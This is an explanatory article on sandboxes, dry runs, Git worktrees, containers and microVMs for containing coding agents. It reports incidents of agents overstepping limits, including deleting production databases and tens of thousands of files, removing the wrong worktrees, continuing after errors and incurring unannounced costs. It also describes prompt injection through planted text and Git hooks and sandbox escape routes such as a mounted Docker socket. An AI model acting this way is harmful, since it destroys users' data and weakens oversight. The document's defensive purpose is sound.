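# Sandboxes and Dry Runs for AI Agents That Change Code or Shared Systems

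## What an agent can change, and where a change can be stopped

A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task by calling tools. It reads and edits files, runs commands, and looks at each result before choosing the next step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Coding agents can also operate databases, cloud accounts and messaging services, so their mistakes can affect work that other people depend on.

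Sandboxes and dry runs are two ways to contain those mistakes. A sandbox is an enforced limit on which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. A dry run is a mode in which a tool reports what it would change without changing anything. Programmers used both long before language models existed. They are more pressing with agents because, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out, an agent may run hundreds of commands on a person's machine with that person's full privileges.

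### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle as OpenAI built it. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, a set of instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running a shell command. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message for the user with no further tool call.

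Every change therefore starts with a request that the harness could refuse. Once the action begins, the harness has less control, and how much less depends on the tool. Zhong and colleagues separate built-in tools, such as a file editor that the harness implements and can check path by path, from the shell tool, which passes an arbitrary command to the operating system. A shell command can start other programs, which can do things that appear nowhere in the command. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude can do anything the user could do from the command line.

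### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to rename the database column `surname` to `family_name` and update the code that uses it. The agent's workspace is the directory that holds its copy of the code.

| Step | What changes | Who else feels it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the code for `surname` | Nothing | Nobody |
| 2. Edit the files that use the column | Files in the workspace | Nobody yet |
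| 3. Write a migration, a script that renames the column | One more file in the workspace | Nobody yet |
| 4. Run the migration to try it out | Whichever database the configuration points to | Nobody, the team or the customers |
| 5. Run the tests | Whatever the tests touch, often that same database | Nobody, the team or the customers |
| 6. Push the branch and open a pull request (a proposal to merge it) | The shared repository; notifications go out | Reviewers and automated build jobs |
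| 7. Merge | The main branch | Everyone who builds on it |
| 8. Deploy the migration and the new code | The production database, meaning the live one, and the running shop | Customers |

The danger is easiest to miss in steps 4 and 5, because the command looks the same whether it reaches a private copy or the live system. An address in a configuration file determines which one it reaches, and the agent may never have opened that file.

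*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tests almost exactly this situation. It is based on a July 2025 incident in which the coding agent of the programming platform Replit deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes. The offline version is a small repository whose tests recreate a table in a database that the live site also uses. The agent's task is to repair a broken search function. Running the tests to check the repair, as any careful programmer would, wipes 1,206 records. The models tested wiped the records in about half of the sessions. No records were lost in any of the 15 sessions of a control version, which was identical except that its tests used a temporary database.

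Step 8 can delete data if a migration tool generates the script. Renaming a column keeps its data, and a second rename reverses the change. But some tools compare the old table definition with the new one, find one column missing and another added, and generate a script that deletes `surname` with all its data and creates an empty `family_name`. That script differs from one that renames the column by only a line or two.

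### What it takes to undo an effect

Edits inside the workspace are local and usually reversible. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. A push, a merge or a rename in the team's test database changes shared state, meaning anything that other people or systems rely on. People can usually undo such a change, but the repair can take hours, and other things may break in the meantime. Nobody can undo deleting data that has no copy, emailing a customer or disclosing a password.

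Whether an effect can be undone depends at least as much on the environment as on the command. Local damage can be permanent. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because a shell expands an unescaped `~` to that directory's path. Backups make a deleted database recoverable only to the extent that they are recent and complete. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported a case from July in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database, only part of which was restored from backups.

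Two studies give some idea of how often the effects of agents' actions can't be undone, though they drew on very different samples. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Among the cases where they could tell whether recovery was possible, 31% were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% were beyond recovery. These reports are complaints and security disclosures, and people are more likely to write up a bad loss than a small one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at ordinary traffic. Claude classified a sample of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's customers' agents and judged 0.8% irreversible. Many of those were presumably intended, like the paper's example of an email to a customer. Still, 0.8% is one call in 125, and a long session can contain hundreds of calls, although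 the irreversible ones probably cluster in certain kinds of work.

### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks by origin:

- User misuse covers malice and also carelessness, such as asking for a destructive command one does not understand.
- Model misbehaviour is harmful action that nobody requested.
- External attackers work through the tools, files and network connections that an agent uses. Their characteristic method is prompt injection, text planted in a web page or document in the hope that the model will take it for an instruction.

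In the renaming task, a developer might give the model the production password to save time. If a migration fails, the model might reset the whole database. An attacker might use hidden text in a package's documentation to ask the model to send the password to an outside address.

Most of the recorded harm has come from ordinary mistakes, although researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks. Wang and colleagues catalogued incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 72 that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker, and data loss was the most common result, with 32 cases. Of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on shipped products, 88 involved an adversary. This difference matters for defence because software that scans for injected instructions will not flag a README that truthfully states that the tests and the live site share a database.

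Their count of incidents without an attacker, which includes some from companies' own test environments, rose from 13 in all of 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Other counts differ because they include different kinds of incident. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a post for the security vendor Cyera, screened 7,246 public records and found 188 cases of direct harm to organisations without an outside attacker between September 2023 and May 2026. It lists 65 incidents of deleted data or code, but its category totals add up to 218 rather than 188, and it does not explain the difference. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) has 92 failures without an attacker among its 487 records, 87 of them with real consequences.

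These counts can't give a failure rate because, as Kumar and colleagues stress, they come from public disclosures, and nobody knows how many agent runs ended well. The steep rise could reflect more agents at work, more people reporting, or both. The counts do establish that agents regularly cause damage that nobody intended.

### Supervising the agent, or limiting it

Anthropic divides the remedies into supervision and containment. In supervision, a person or a second model watches what the agent is doing and allows it or stops it, which makes harm less likely. Containment limits what the agent can do, through sandboxes, virtual machines and restricted network access. These limits cap the blast radius, which is the most damage the agent could do with the access it has.

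A large blast radius can go unnoticed for a long time. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who let their agents run commands without individual approval on machines that held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a whole table, against production. Both tables were scratch copies that the developers meant to rebuild, so no data was lost and the organisation did not treat the commands as security incidents. The same permissions would also have let the agents delete the customer records.

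Containment can protect against harm regardless of where it started. Anthropic argues that a password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from there, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. Supervision misses some harmful actions because people who answer many prompts stop reading them (approval fatigue), and models that review actions make mistakes too.

Better models are less likely to make mistakes. When Wang and colleagues reran 63 of their rebuilt incidents with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caused harm in 12% of sessions where the hazard was present, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models they had tested first. But agents have also been given more access. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, an idea it would have rejected a year earlier.

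Containment also blocks useful work. An agent that cannot reach the production database cannot deploy the migration, so somebody else has to. Narrower permissions reduce this problem. With read-only access, for example, the agent could check which rows have an empty `surname` but could not rename the column. Containment also does not prevent damage inside the boundary, so an agent confined to its workspace can still delete everything in it.

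### Four places to stop a change

Before the call runs, the harness can ask a person to approve it, pass it to an automated reviewer, or compare it with a list of forbidden commands. It can also leave a dangerous tool switched off. A refusal at this point leaves nothing to clean up. But whoever decides usually sees the text of a command and has to guess its effect. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, a routine build command, in a project with a malicious dependency. The prompt shows the build command, while the dependency's script reads the user's private login key. They count 52 reports in which a filter failed because it judged the wording of a command.

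During execution, a sandbox or a restricted database account can block the effect itself, so that the tests start but their connection to production fails. This only helps with calls that go through the sandbox or account. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers the shell tool that Codex provides, whereas tools added through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside services to agents, must enforce their own limits. A database tool connected that way could run the migration outside the sandbox. A person can also interrupt a call, for example by pressing Esc in Claude Code, but this doesn't restore rows the call has already deleted.

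A system can hold an agent's work for inspection before release, meaning before a change becomes lasting or visible to others. Pull requests do this for code, and staged effects extend the idea to outward actions, which the system prepares but does not carry out until somebody approves them. The reviewer can then inspect an actual result, such as the edited code or a renamed column in a copy of the database. However, the system must hold back every effect. A pull request holds back the edited files but not the changes the agent made to a shared test database while preparing them.

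After a change is made, it can sometimes be undone by restoring an earlier version from Git, loading a backup, or running a compensating action such as renaming a column back. Undo may cover less than users assume. Claude Code's rewind feature restores files that the agent changed with its editing tools, but Anthropic says it does not track databases, outside services, deployments, or files changed by shell commands.

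Undoing a mistake also depends on somebody noticing it, and the agent can't be relied on to do so. In 68% of the reports that showed how the agent reacted, Zhong and colleagues found that it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Users noticed at once in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known, and late or never in the rest. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a small development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without any warning, and the developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400.

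## Git worktrees: a separate working copy for each agent

Two agents working in the same directory can spoil each other's results. If one runs the tests while the other is halfway through the `surname` change, the tests fail because of the unfinished change, and the agent that ran them may start repairing code that was never broken. The usual remedy is to give each agent its own directory. Git, the version control system that most programmers use, supports this with worktrees. A worktree is an extra working directory attached to the same repository, with its own files and its own branch.

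### What a worktree is on disk

An ordinary repository keeps the project's history and settings in a hidden directory, `.git`, next to the project's files. The command `git worktree add ../rename-surname` creates a second directory, fills it with the project's files and starts a new branch, also named `rename-surname`. According to Git's manual, the new directory's `.git` is a text file that points to a private subdirectory inside the original repository, `.git/worktrees/rename-surname`. Git uses that subdirectory for the few records specific to this worktree and the main `.git` for everything else, including the project's history.

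| Private to each worktree | Common to all worktrees of the repository |
|---|---|
| The project's files | The object store, which holds the contents of every commit (saved version) |
| `HEAD`, the record of the current branch or commit | Branches and tags |
| The index, a list of the file versions that will go into the next commit | Configuration, including the addresses of remote copies |
| The log of earlier positions of `HEAD` | Hooks, scripts that Git runs at set moments, such as before a commit |
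| The state of an unfinished bisect (a search for the commit that caused a bug) | The stash, a stack of unfinished changes that someone has set aside |

The stash is in the right-hand column because Git stores it as `refs/stash`, and worktrees share all references whose names begin with `refs/`, apart from three groups. If agent A stashes its edits, agent B stashes its own, and A then runs `git stash pop`, A gets B's edits.

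Worktrees share the same history, so a new one takes up disk space only for its files, and a commit made in one is immediately available in the others. A worktree is not a backup, because if someone destroys the main `.git`, every linked worktree keeps its current files but loses its history.

Git won't normally check out the same branch in two worktrees, since a commit in one would move the branch that the other has checked out. So while the developer has `main` checked out, an agent in another worktree can't switch to it by accident. But the worktrees share their branches, and the low-level command `git update-ref` can move `main` from any of them. The developer's next `git status` would then list changes the developer never made.

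### From creation to review

In Claude Code, `claude --worktree rename-surname` creates the directory `.claude/worktrees/rename-surname` with a branch named `worktree-rename-surname`, and starts a session there. According to Anthropic's documentation, the branch starts by default from the remote repository's default branch, usually `main`, so the agent doesn't see the developer's unpushed commits. A setting makes new worktrees start from the developer's current commit instead, but they still don't include uncommitted edits.

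A new worktree contains only the files that Git tracks. Many projects keep local settings, often including passwords, in a `.env` file and tell Git to ignore it so that it never enters the shared history. The new worktree lacks that file, and usually the installed packages too, so the program may not start. Claude Code copies ignored files into each new worktree if the project lists them in a `.worktreeinclude` file.

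Copying `.env` into a worktree can undo much of the separation. If the file points to the team's test database, the agent in the renaming task will still run its migration there.

The agent then edits, tests and commits in its own directory. To review the result, a person can run `git diff main...worktree-rename-surname`, which shows what the branch has changed since it split from `main`, or read the same comparison in a pull request. The diff leaves out uncommitted edits, ignored files and anything the agent did outside Git, such as running the migration.

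The agent can also create a worktree mid-session if the user asks. Subagents, which a main agent starts to handle parts of a task, can each have their own worktree. Claude Code automatically deletes a subagent's worktree if it contains no changes when the subagent finishes. Cursor, a code editor built around agents, and OpenAI's Codex app also run agents in worktrees.

### A clean merge that breaks the program

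When two agents work in separate directories, their changes aren't combined until the merge. Git compares each branch with the last version they had in common, then combines the two sets of changes. It reports a conflict when both branches have changed the same or adjacent lines. Git compares the text without analyzing what the program does.

In the online shop, suppose agent A renames the function `get_surname` to `get_family_name` and updates every call it can find. Meanwhile agent B, in another worktree, adds a feature that prints letters to customers. B's copy still has the old name, so B's new code calls `get_surname`.

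| File | Agent A's branch | Agent B's branch | After the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| `customers.py` | Defines `get_family_name` | Defines `get_surname` | Defines `get_family_name` |
| `orders.py` | Calls `get_family_name` | Calls `get_surname` | Calls `get_family_name` |
| `letters.py` | Does not exist | Calls `get_surname` | Calls `get_surname`, which no longer exists |

The two branches changed different lines, so Git merges them without a conflict. Both agents did their jobs correctly, and each one's tests passed in its own worktree. But the merged program fails as soon as it needs `letters.py`. In a compiled language, the build would catch the missing function, but in Python the error appears only when something loads or runs that code, which could take weeks if the shop prints letters once a month.

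A mismatch that produces no error message can do more harm. If A had kept a function's name but changed its result from pounds to pence, B's new code would have run without an error and charged customers a hundred times too much.

The remedy is to update B's branch with the new `main` after A's branch merges, then rerun the tests before merging B's. A merge queue automates this by testing each approved pull request on top of those ahead of it. This only works if some test exercises the letters, which gives reviewers another reason to ask for tests with an agent's new code. It also helps to hand out tasks with little overlap, since a rename that touches forty files is a poor task to run alongside five others.

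### What agents in separate worktrees still share

A worktree separates project files. Most of the machine stays common to every agent that runs on it:

- **Ports.** Two agents that both start the shop's web server on port 3000 collide. The second server fails to start, or the second agent tests its change against the first agent's server and reports that it works.
- **Databases.** Unless somebody sets up separate databases, all worktrees use whichever one the configuration names.
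- **Caches.** Package managers and build tools often keep one cache per user, so an agent that clears or corrupts it affects the others.
- **The home directory.** Login keys, cloud credentials and personal settings are as readable from a worktree as from anywhere else.
- **Git's own data.** A change to the configuration or a hook takes effect in every worktree, including the developer's.

Permissions can also carry over between worktrees. When a Claude Code user answers a prompt with "don't ask again" in a worktree, the tool usually saves that approval in the main checkout (the original working directory). The approval then applies to every worktree of the repository, and it remains after the worktree where the user gave it is removed.

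In an isolated session, Claude Code blocks its own editing tools from changing files in the main checkout. It also blocks shell commands that start there or point Git at it, as well as some commands whose text doesn't make clear where Git would run. But these checks don't track which files a shell command writes. Anthropic gives the example of `cp`, the copy command. If an agent uses it to overwrite a file in the main checkout, the worktree checks allow it, and only the user's general permission rules or a sandbox could stop it.

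So worktrees prevent collisions between cooperating agents, but they are not a security boundary. An agent misled by a prompt injection could write a hook from inside its worktree, and Git would run that script with the developer's full privileges the next time the developer commits in the main checkout. Anthropic guards against a similar attack that uses filter drivers, which are shell commands that Git runs on files as it checks them out. When Claude Code creates a worktree, it skips any filter drivers defined in the repository's own configuration because, Anthropic says, anything able to write to the repository, including Claude, could have added them. Confining an agent that doesn't cooperate requires limits that the operating system's kernel enforces.

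### Links that lead out of a copy

A directory that looks separate can still contain links to the original. On Linux and macOS these are usually symbolic links, small files that redirect programs to another path. Windows also has junctions, which redirect from one directory to another. A program that opens what it finds in a folder will usually follow these links without any sign that it has left the folder.

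In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in this way. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a "mirror" of a project on Windows. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions that led to the working project. The script followed the junctions and deleted the files it found there, but left the junctions in place. It logged 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer said this took 103 seconds.

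InternetUA (2026) explains in *«Я щось зламав»* that the developer wanted fixes tried in the mirror, a test copy, so that the working files would stay untouched, and that ten earlier repair jobs had gone smoothly. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the mirror was a Git worktree, and `git worktree add` does not create junctions to the original project. But people add links to worktrees by hand, for instance to avoid reinstalling packages or copying a large dataset, and a carelessly written cleanup script would follow those links in the same way.

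The deletion also reached the project's `.git` directory. The index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but the files' stored contents were gone. The developer admitted to having no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. The agent admitted what it had done in a message that began by telling the developer to stop and read, but the script had already finished. The developer is the only source for this account. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces it to a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss. The mechanism, however, is well known and easy to reproduce.

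The general rule is to resolve links before checking a path. Suppose a cleanup tool may delete only inside `C:\work\mirror`, and meets the file `C:\work\mirror\data\prices.csv`. Judged by its text, the path is fine. If `data` is a junction to `C:\work\live\data`, the file is really `C:\work\live\data\prices.csv`, and the tool should refuse. A sound check goes as follows:

1. Turn the path into an absolute one and remove any `..` steps.
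2. Follow every link along the way, including links in the middle of the path, to find the real location.
3. Resolve the permitted directory in the same way.
4. Compare the two folder by folder, so that `C:\work\mirror-old` does not pass merely because its name starts with `C:\work\mirror`.

Checking only the top directory isn't enough, because the 614 junctions were inside a directory that the agent was entitled to delete. A recursive deletion has to check each entry as it reaches it and, if the entry is a link, remove the link without touching its target. Standard tools often do this already. Python's `shutil.rmtree` stopped emptying the targets of junctions in version 3.8, and Anthropic states that Claude Code deletes only the link when it removes a worktree on Windows. An agent that writes its own deletion script gives up these protections. Counting the files beforehand might also have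 exposed the problem, since the script was about to delete more than seven times as many files as the old mirror held.

Symbolic links can also cause problems when a worktree is created. Before version 2.1.212, if a repository contained a symbolic link where Claude Code puts its worktrees, Claude Code followed the link and could create files outside the repository. It no longer follows such links. It also rejects a directory whose Git data leads back to the main checkout, because running a command such as `git reset --hard` there would discard the developer's uncommitted changes instead of the agent's.

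Resolving paths leaves two risks. First, another program can replace a folder with a link between the check and the deletion. Second, a hard link is a second name for the same file, so it has no target to resolve. Deleting one name leaves the other intact, but editing the file in place changes it under both names. Some package managers save space by filling project folders with hard links to a central store, so an agent that patches a package in one project may be patching it for every project on the machine.

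### What removal deletes

When the work is merged or abandoned, somebody removes the worktree. `git worktree remove` refuses if the directory contains modified tracked files or new files that Git doesn't track. Adding `--force` overrides the refusal. What a forced removal destroys depends on how far each piece of work had got:

| State of the work | After `git worktree remove --force` |
|---|---|
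| Commits on a branch | Safe, because the branch and the object store are in the main repository |
| Commits made without a branch | Still in the object store, but nothing points to them; Git eventually clears them out |
| Changes added to the index but not committed | The contents linger for a while without file names |
| Other edits and new files | Gone, because Git never stored a copy |

For the two middle rows, `git fsck --lost-found` can search for the leftover objects, which Git normally keeps for a couple of weeks. The worktree's own log of `HEAD` positions would make the search easier, but Git deletes it along with the worktree.

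The protection doesn't cover ignored files, because Git doesn't count them when it checks whether a worktree is clean. Even without `--force`, `git worktree remove` silently deletes an edited `.env` or a local database file that the agent has filled. A general deletion command such as `rm -rf` skips all of Git's checks.

When Claude Code removes a worktree, it also deletes the branch it created, which Git's command doesn't do. Choosing "remove" at the end of a session can therefore lose commits that `git worktree remove --force` would have kept. To make that less likely, Claude Code checks for uncommitted changes, new files and new commits when an interactive session ends, and prompts the user if it finds any. It also periodically removes old worktrees from subagents and background sessions, except those with uncommitted changes or unpushed commits. While an agent is running, Claude Code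 keeps its worktree locked, and Git won't remove a locked worktree unless someone gives `--force` twice.

Automatic cleanup may delete worktrees that are still in use. In *Cursor deletes active git worktree regulary*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, several people report that worktrees disappeared while they were working in them. One lost work twice and suspected the cleanup feature, though another couldn't reproduce the fault. An agent can also remove the wrong worktrees, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did on machines it had mistaken for others.

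Cleanup can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving things behind. *Cleaning Up After Claude Worktrees* (Owain.Codes, 2026) describes a script that gave each new worktree its own copy of a website's database. A reader found their database server filling up with copies whose worktrees no longer existed. The script deleted a database when Claude Code removed the worktree, but not when the user archived a chat, which is how the blogger usually finished a job. A fallback sweep searched for databases by a prefix taken from the main database's name, so it missed every copy made before the blogger renamed that database. The new version compares the databases with Git's list of existing worktrees, marks the databases it created, and has a dry run.

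## Operating-system sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Sandboxes, unlike worktrees, rely on the operating system's kernel, which controls the disk, the network and every running program. A program must make a system call to open a file, and the kernel either opens the file or returns an error. Limits enforced by the kernel also apply to any program that the first one starts, including a script hidden in a dependency.

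Isolation methods differ in which kernel handles a program's system calls. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) separates methods that use the kernel of the host (the real machine) from methods that give each workload its own. By that measure, a container is weaker than a virtual machine because it shares the host's kernel. Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, is harder to rank because it also shares the host's kernel but enforces a detailed policy inside it. Prasakis thinks the comparison depends on the attack considered and does not settle it.

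### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox runs a command directly on the developer's machine but removes some of its permissions. On macOS, the harness starts the command under a Seatbelt profile, a set of rules about which paths the command may read or write and whether it may use the network. The kernel checks the command's actions against the profile.

On Linux, products combine several tools:

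- **Bubblewrap** gives a command its own view of the filesystem. It can present the whole disk as read-only and leave just the project folder writable.
- **Landlock** lets an ordinary program give up access to files and network ports, both for itself and for everything it starts.
- **Seccomp** blocks chosen types of system call, such as those that load code into the kernel.

Seccomp can't protect particular files by itself because a program passes a file name to the kernel as a memory address, and the filter can't read the name stored there. So products pair seccomp with bubblewrap or Landlock.

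Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe a Linux sandbox for agents that combines Landlock and seccomp. It starts a command in five steps:

1. The sandbox creates a child process.
2. The child gives up access to everything outside the permitted paths and ports, using Landlock.
3. It installs a seccomp filter.
4. It waits until a supervisor in the parent process is ready.
5. Only then does it run the agent's command.

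The supervisor handles decisions that nobody can make in advance, such as whether to allow a connection to an address that the program has just looked up. Seccomp pauses the system call and passes it to the supervisor. A hostile program could present a permitted address for the check, then replace it before the kernel reads it. Sandlock prevents this by copying the address once, checking the copy, and using it to make the connection itself.

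In ten checks, Sandlock allowed and blocked what its policy required. For example, it blocked a write outside the permitted folders and allowed one inside them. These checks confirm that the rules take effect, but they are much milder than a deliberate attempt to break out.

Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, while the same command took about 44 times as long from start to finish in a Docker container. A database ran as fast inside Sandlock as outside it. Python, `make`, Node and the test runner `pytest` worked unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders.

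An agent in a process sandbox works on the developer's real machine, with its installed programs and any files that the rules leave readable, which makes setup easy. But the sandbox is no more secure than the kernel it runs on. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel vulnerabilities from their threat model and recommend a microVM where mutually hostile customers share a machine.

### Containers

A container gives a group of processes what looks like a machine of their own. Docker is the best-known tool for running containers. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) describes how such tools combine three kernel features. Namespaces give the processes their own filesystem, network and process list. Control groups limit how much processor time, memory and disk or network traffic they can use. Seccomp restricts their system calls.

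Bubblewrap also uses namespaces, so the distinction between a process sandbox and a container is partly a convention. A container usually starts from an image, a packaged system with its own programs and libraries. An agent inside the container can see the image and any host folders that somebody has mounted (made available inside), but not the rest of the developer's home directory. The agent can install packages or break the container's system files, and the developer can delete the container and start another.

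Somebody has to build and maintain the container image. All containers on a machine also share the same kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a process escape its container. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* therefore describes ordinary containers as suitable for trusted workloads but too weak for untrusted ones.

A careless setting can make it much easier for an agent to escape its sandbox. Some developers mount the host's Docker socket, the file through which programs control Docker, so that the agent can build its own containers. Anthropic warns that access to this socket effectively grants access to the host. A program that controls Docker can use it to start a new container with the host's whole disk mounted.

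A process sandbox may also fail to start inside a container, because the container lacks permission to create more namespaces. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* suggests turning off the Codex agent's sandbox in that case and relying on the container alone. It adds that a malicious project could then steal anything inside the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

### gVisor

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between a container and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and intercepts the container's system calls. It determines what access to the host they need. An attacker who knows a flaw in the Linux kernel can't simply trigger it from inside the container, because the Sentry receives the call first.

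Anthropic uses gVisor to sandbox the code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service. The container is on Anthropic's servers, so the user's machine isn't at risk, but the agent can't reach the user's files. The agent also loses its workspace when the session ends.

Intercepting system calls takes time. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare company's agents, puts the extra delay at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and the slowdown in sequential file reads at 20% to 40%. It calls this acceptable because the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond and file reads rarely delay it. This reasoning applies less well to coding agents, which spend much of their time on builds and tests that read thousands of files. Wang and Zheng also note that some build tools depend on details of system calls that gVisor handles differently.

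### Virtual machines and microVMs

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel. The agent's system calls go to this kernel, which can reach the host only through simulated devices, such as a disk, a network card or a channel for shared folders. A program called the virtual machine monitor, or hypervisor, provides these devices. To escape, an attacker would have to find a flaw in the monitor or in one of the channels.

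Taking over the guest system inside a virtual machine is much less serious than taking over the host. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that Docker Sandboxes gives agents administrator rights inside their virtual machines because it relies on the hypervisor for protection. Each machine also has its own copy of Docker, so the agent can build and run containers without touching the host's copy.

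A microVM omits most of the hardware that a full virtual machine simulates. Amazon developed the microVM monitor Firecracker for its Lambda service, which runs customers' code on shared machines. Firecracker skips the usual boot software and loads the guest kernel directly. According to *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020), Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, adds less than 5 MB of memory per microVM and can start an application within 125 milliseconds. It also runs inside a process sandbox with seccomp filters, so an attacker who broke out of the virtual machine would still have to escape the sandbox.

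Cloud platforms for agents now commonly use microVMs. *Tide* (2026) explains that one host serves agents from many customers, and containers isolate these agents too weakly because they share a kernel.

### One write outside the project folder

Suppose Anna, a developer at the online shop, asks an agent to work in `/home/anna/shop`. A setup script in the project tries to add a line to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that her shell runs whenever she opens a terminal. A malicious line there would later run with all her privileges.

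| Stage | Process sandbox with bubblewrap | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|
| Before the command starts | The harness makes the disk read-only, except for `shop` and a temporary folder | The monitor starts a guest kernel and shares the `shop` folder with it |
| The file that `~/.bashrc` refers to | Anna's real file | A file on the virtual machine's own disk |
| The kernel that receives the request to write | The host's | The guest's |
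| Result | `Read-only file system` | The write succeeds |
| Effect on Anna's shell | None | None |
| What reaches the model | An error message | A report of success |

Under Seatbelt, the kernel also blocks the write, with the message `Operation not permitted`.

Both methods protect Anna's file, but the agent may respond to them differently. After an error, it may look for another way to make the change or ask to run the command outside the sandbox. In the microVM it sees no error, so it may tell Anna that it has configured her shell when it has configured only the one in the virtual machine.

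If the script writes to `/home/anna/shop/Makefile` instead, the write succeeds in both cases and changes Anna's real file.

### Start-up times and other costs

Two comparisons measured how long isolated environments take to start. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) started each system 300 times. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) compared Edera, a virtual-machine product that the paper presents, with several other systems. Both include Kata Containers, which runs each container inside a small virtual machine.

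| System | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | About 0.1 s | 0.57 s |
| gVisor | About 0.19 s | 0.68 s |
| Kata Containers | Over 0.6 s | 1.9 s |
| Firecracker | No comparable figure | 2.4 s |

The order is the same in both columns, but the times aren't directly comparable. The 2021 study found that starting a container through Docker's background service, as most people do, added about 0.25 seconds. Firecracker's 2.4 seconds is also much longer than its advertised 125 milliseconds. *Goldilocks Isolation* explains that the 2.4 seconds includes everything up to having a container running inside the virtual machine, while the advertised figure covers only the virtual machine's own boot.

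Start-up time matters more when the harness starts new environments often. If an agent runs 200 commands and each gets a fresh Firecracker machine, start-up takes eight minutes in total at the 2025 speed, compared with 2.4 seconds if the whole session uses one machine. With Sandlock, a new sandbox for every command would add about one second in total.

Installing software can take far longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container that needed three Python packages and had nothing stored on the host. It took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages. Preparing everything in advance is difficult because agents decide what they need as they go. In 30.8% of the paper's 6,833 agent sessions, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. The researchers' system keeps several saved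 memory states with common packages already loaded and starts each script from the best match. Start-up was 3 to 22 times faster than with existing approaches that used the same storage.

The time developers spend setting up and using a sandbox may be the larger obstacle. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 26 of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox, seven had stopped doing so, and 35 had never tried. Of the 33 who had used one, eight had trouble with ports and networking, eight disliked setting up their tools again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Most of those who had never used a sandbox said they had never considered it.

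The respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a startup community and a university course, and a third worked in security, so sandbox use may be lower among developers in general. But 26 of them used Codex, which sandboxes commands by default, so some may have used a sandbox without knowing it.

### Codex: three sandbox modes

OpenAI's *Sandbox* defines three modes for Codex on a user's own machine:

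| Mode | Editing files | Running commands |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| `workspace-write` (default for local work) | Allowed in the workspace | Routine commands run inside the sandbox, without network access unless the user enables it |
| `danger-full-access` | Allowed wherever the user has access | No sandbox restrictions |

A separate setting, the approval policy, determines what happens when the agent needs more access than the mode allows. With `on-request`, Codex asks the user or an automated reviewer before exceeding those limits. With `never`, it works within the access it has. An automated build job might combine `read-only` with `never`, so that Codex can inspect the code but can't change it, and the job doesn't stall waiting for approval. Combining full access with `never` removes both the sandbox limits and the approval requests, so a mistaken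 command could delete the user's files.

When Codex starts in a folder under version control, it recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request`. In other folders it recommends `read-only`, presumably because a bad edit is harder to undo there.

Some parts of the workspace stay read-only even in `workspace-write` mode, including `.git` and `.codex`, which holds the agent's own settings. In a worktree, `.git` is a pointer to another directory, and OpenAI protects that directory too. Making `.git` read-only blocks the attack through a planted Git hook, but ordinary commits also write to `.git`, so the agent has to make them outside the sandbox.

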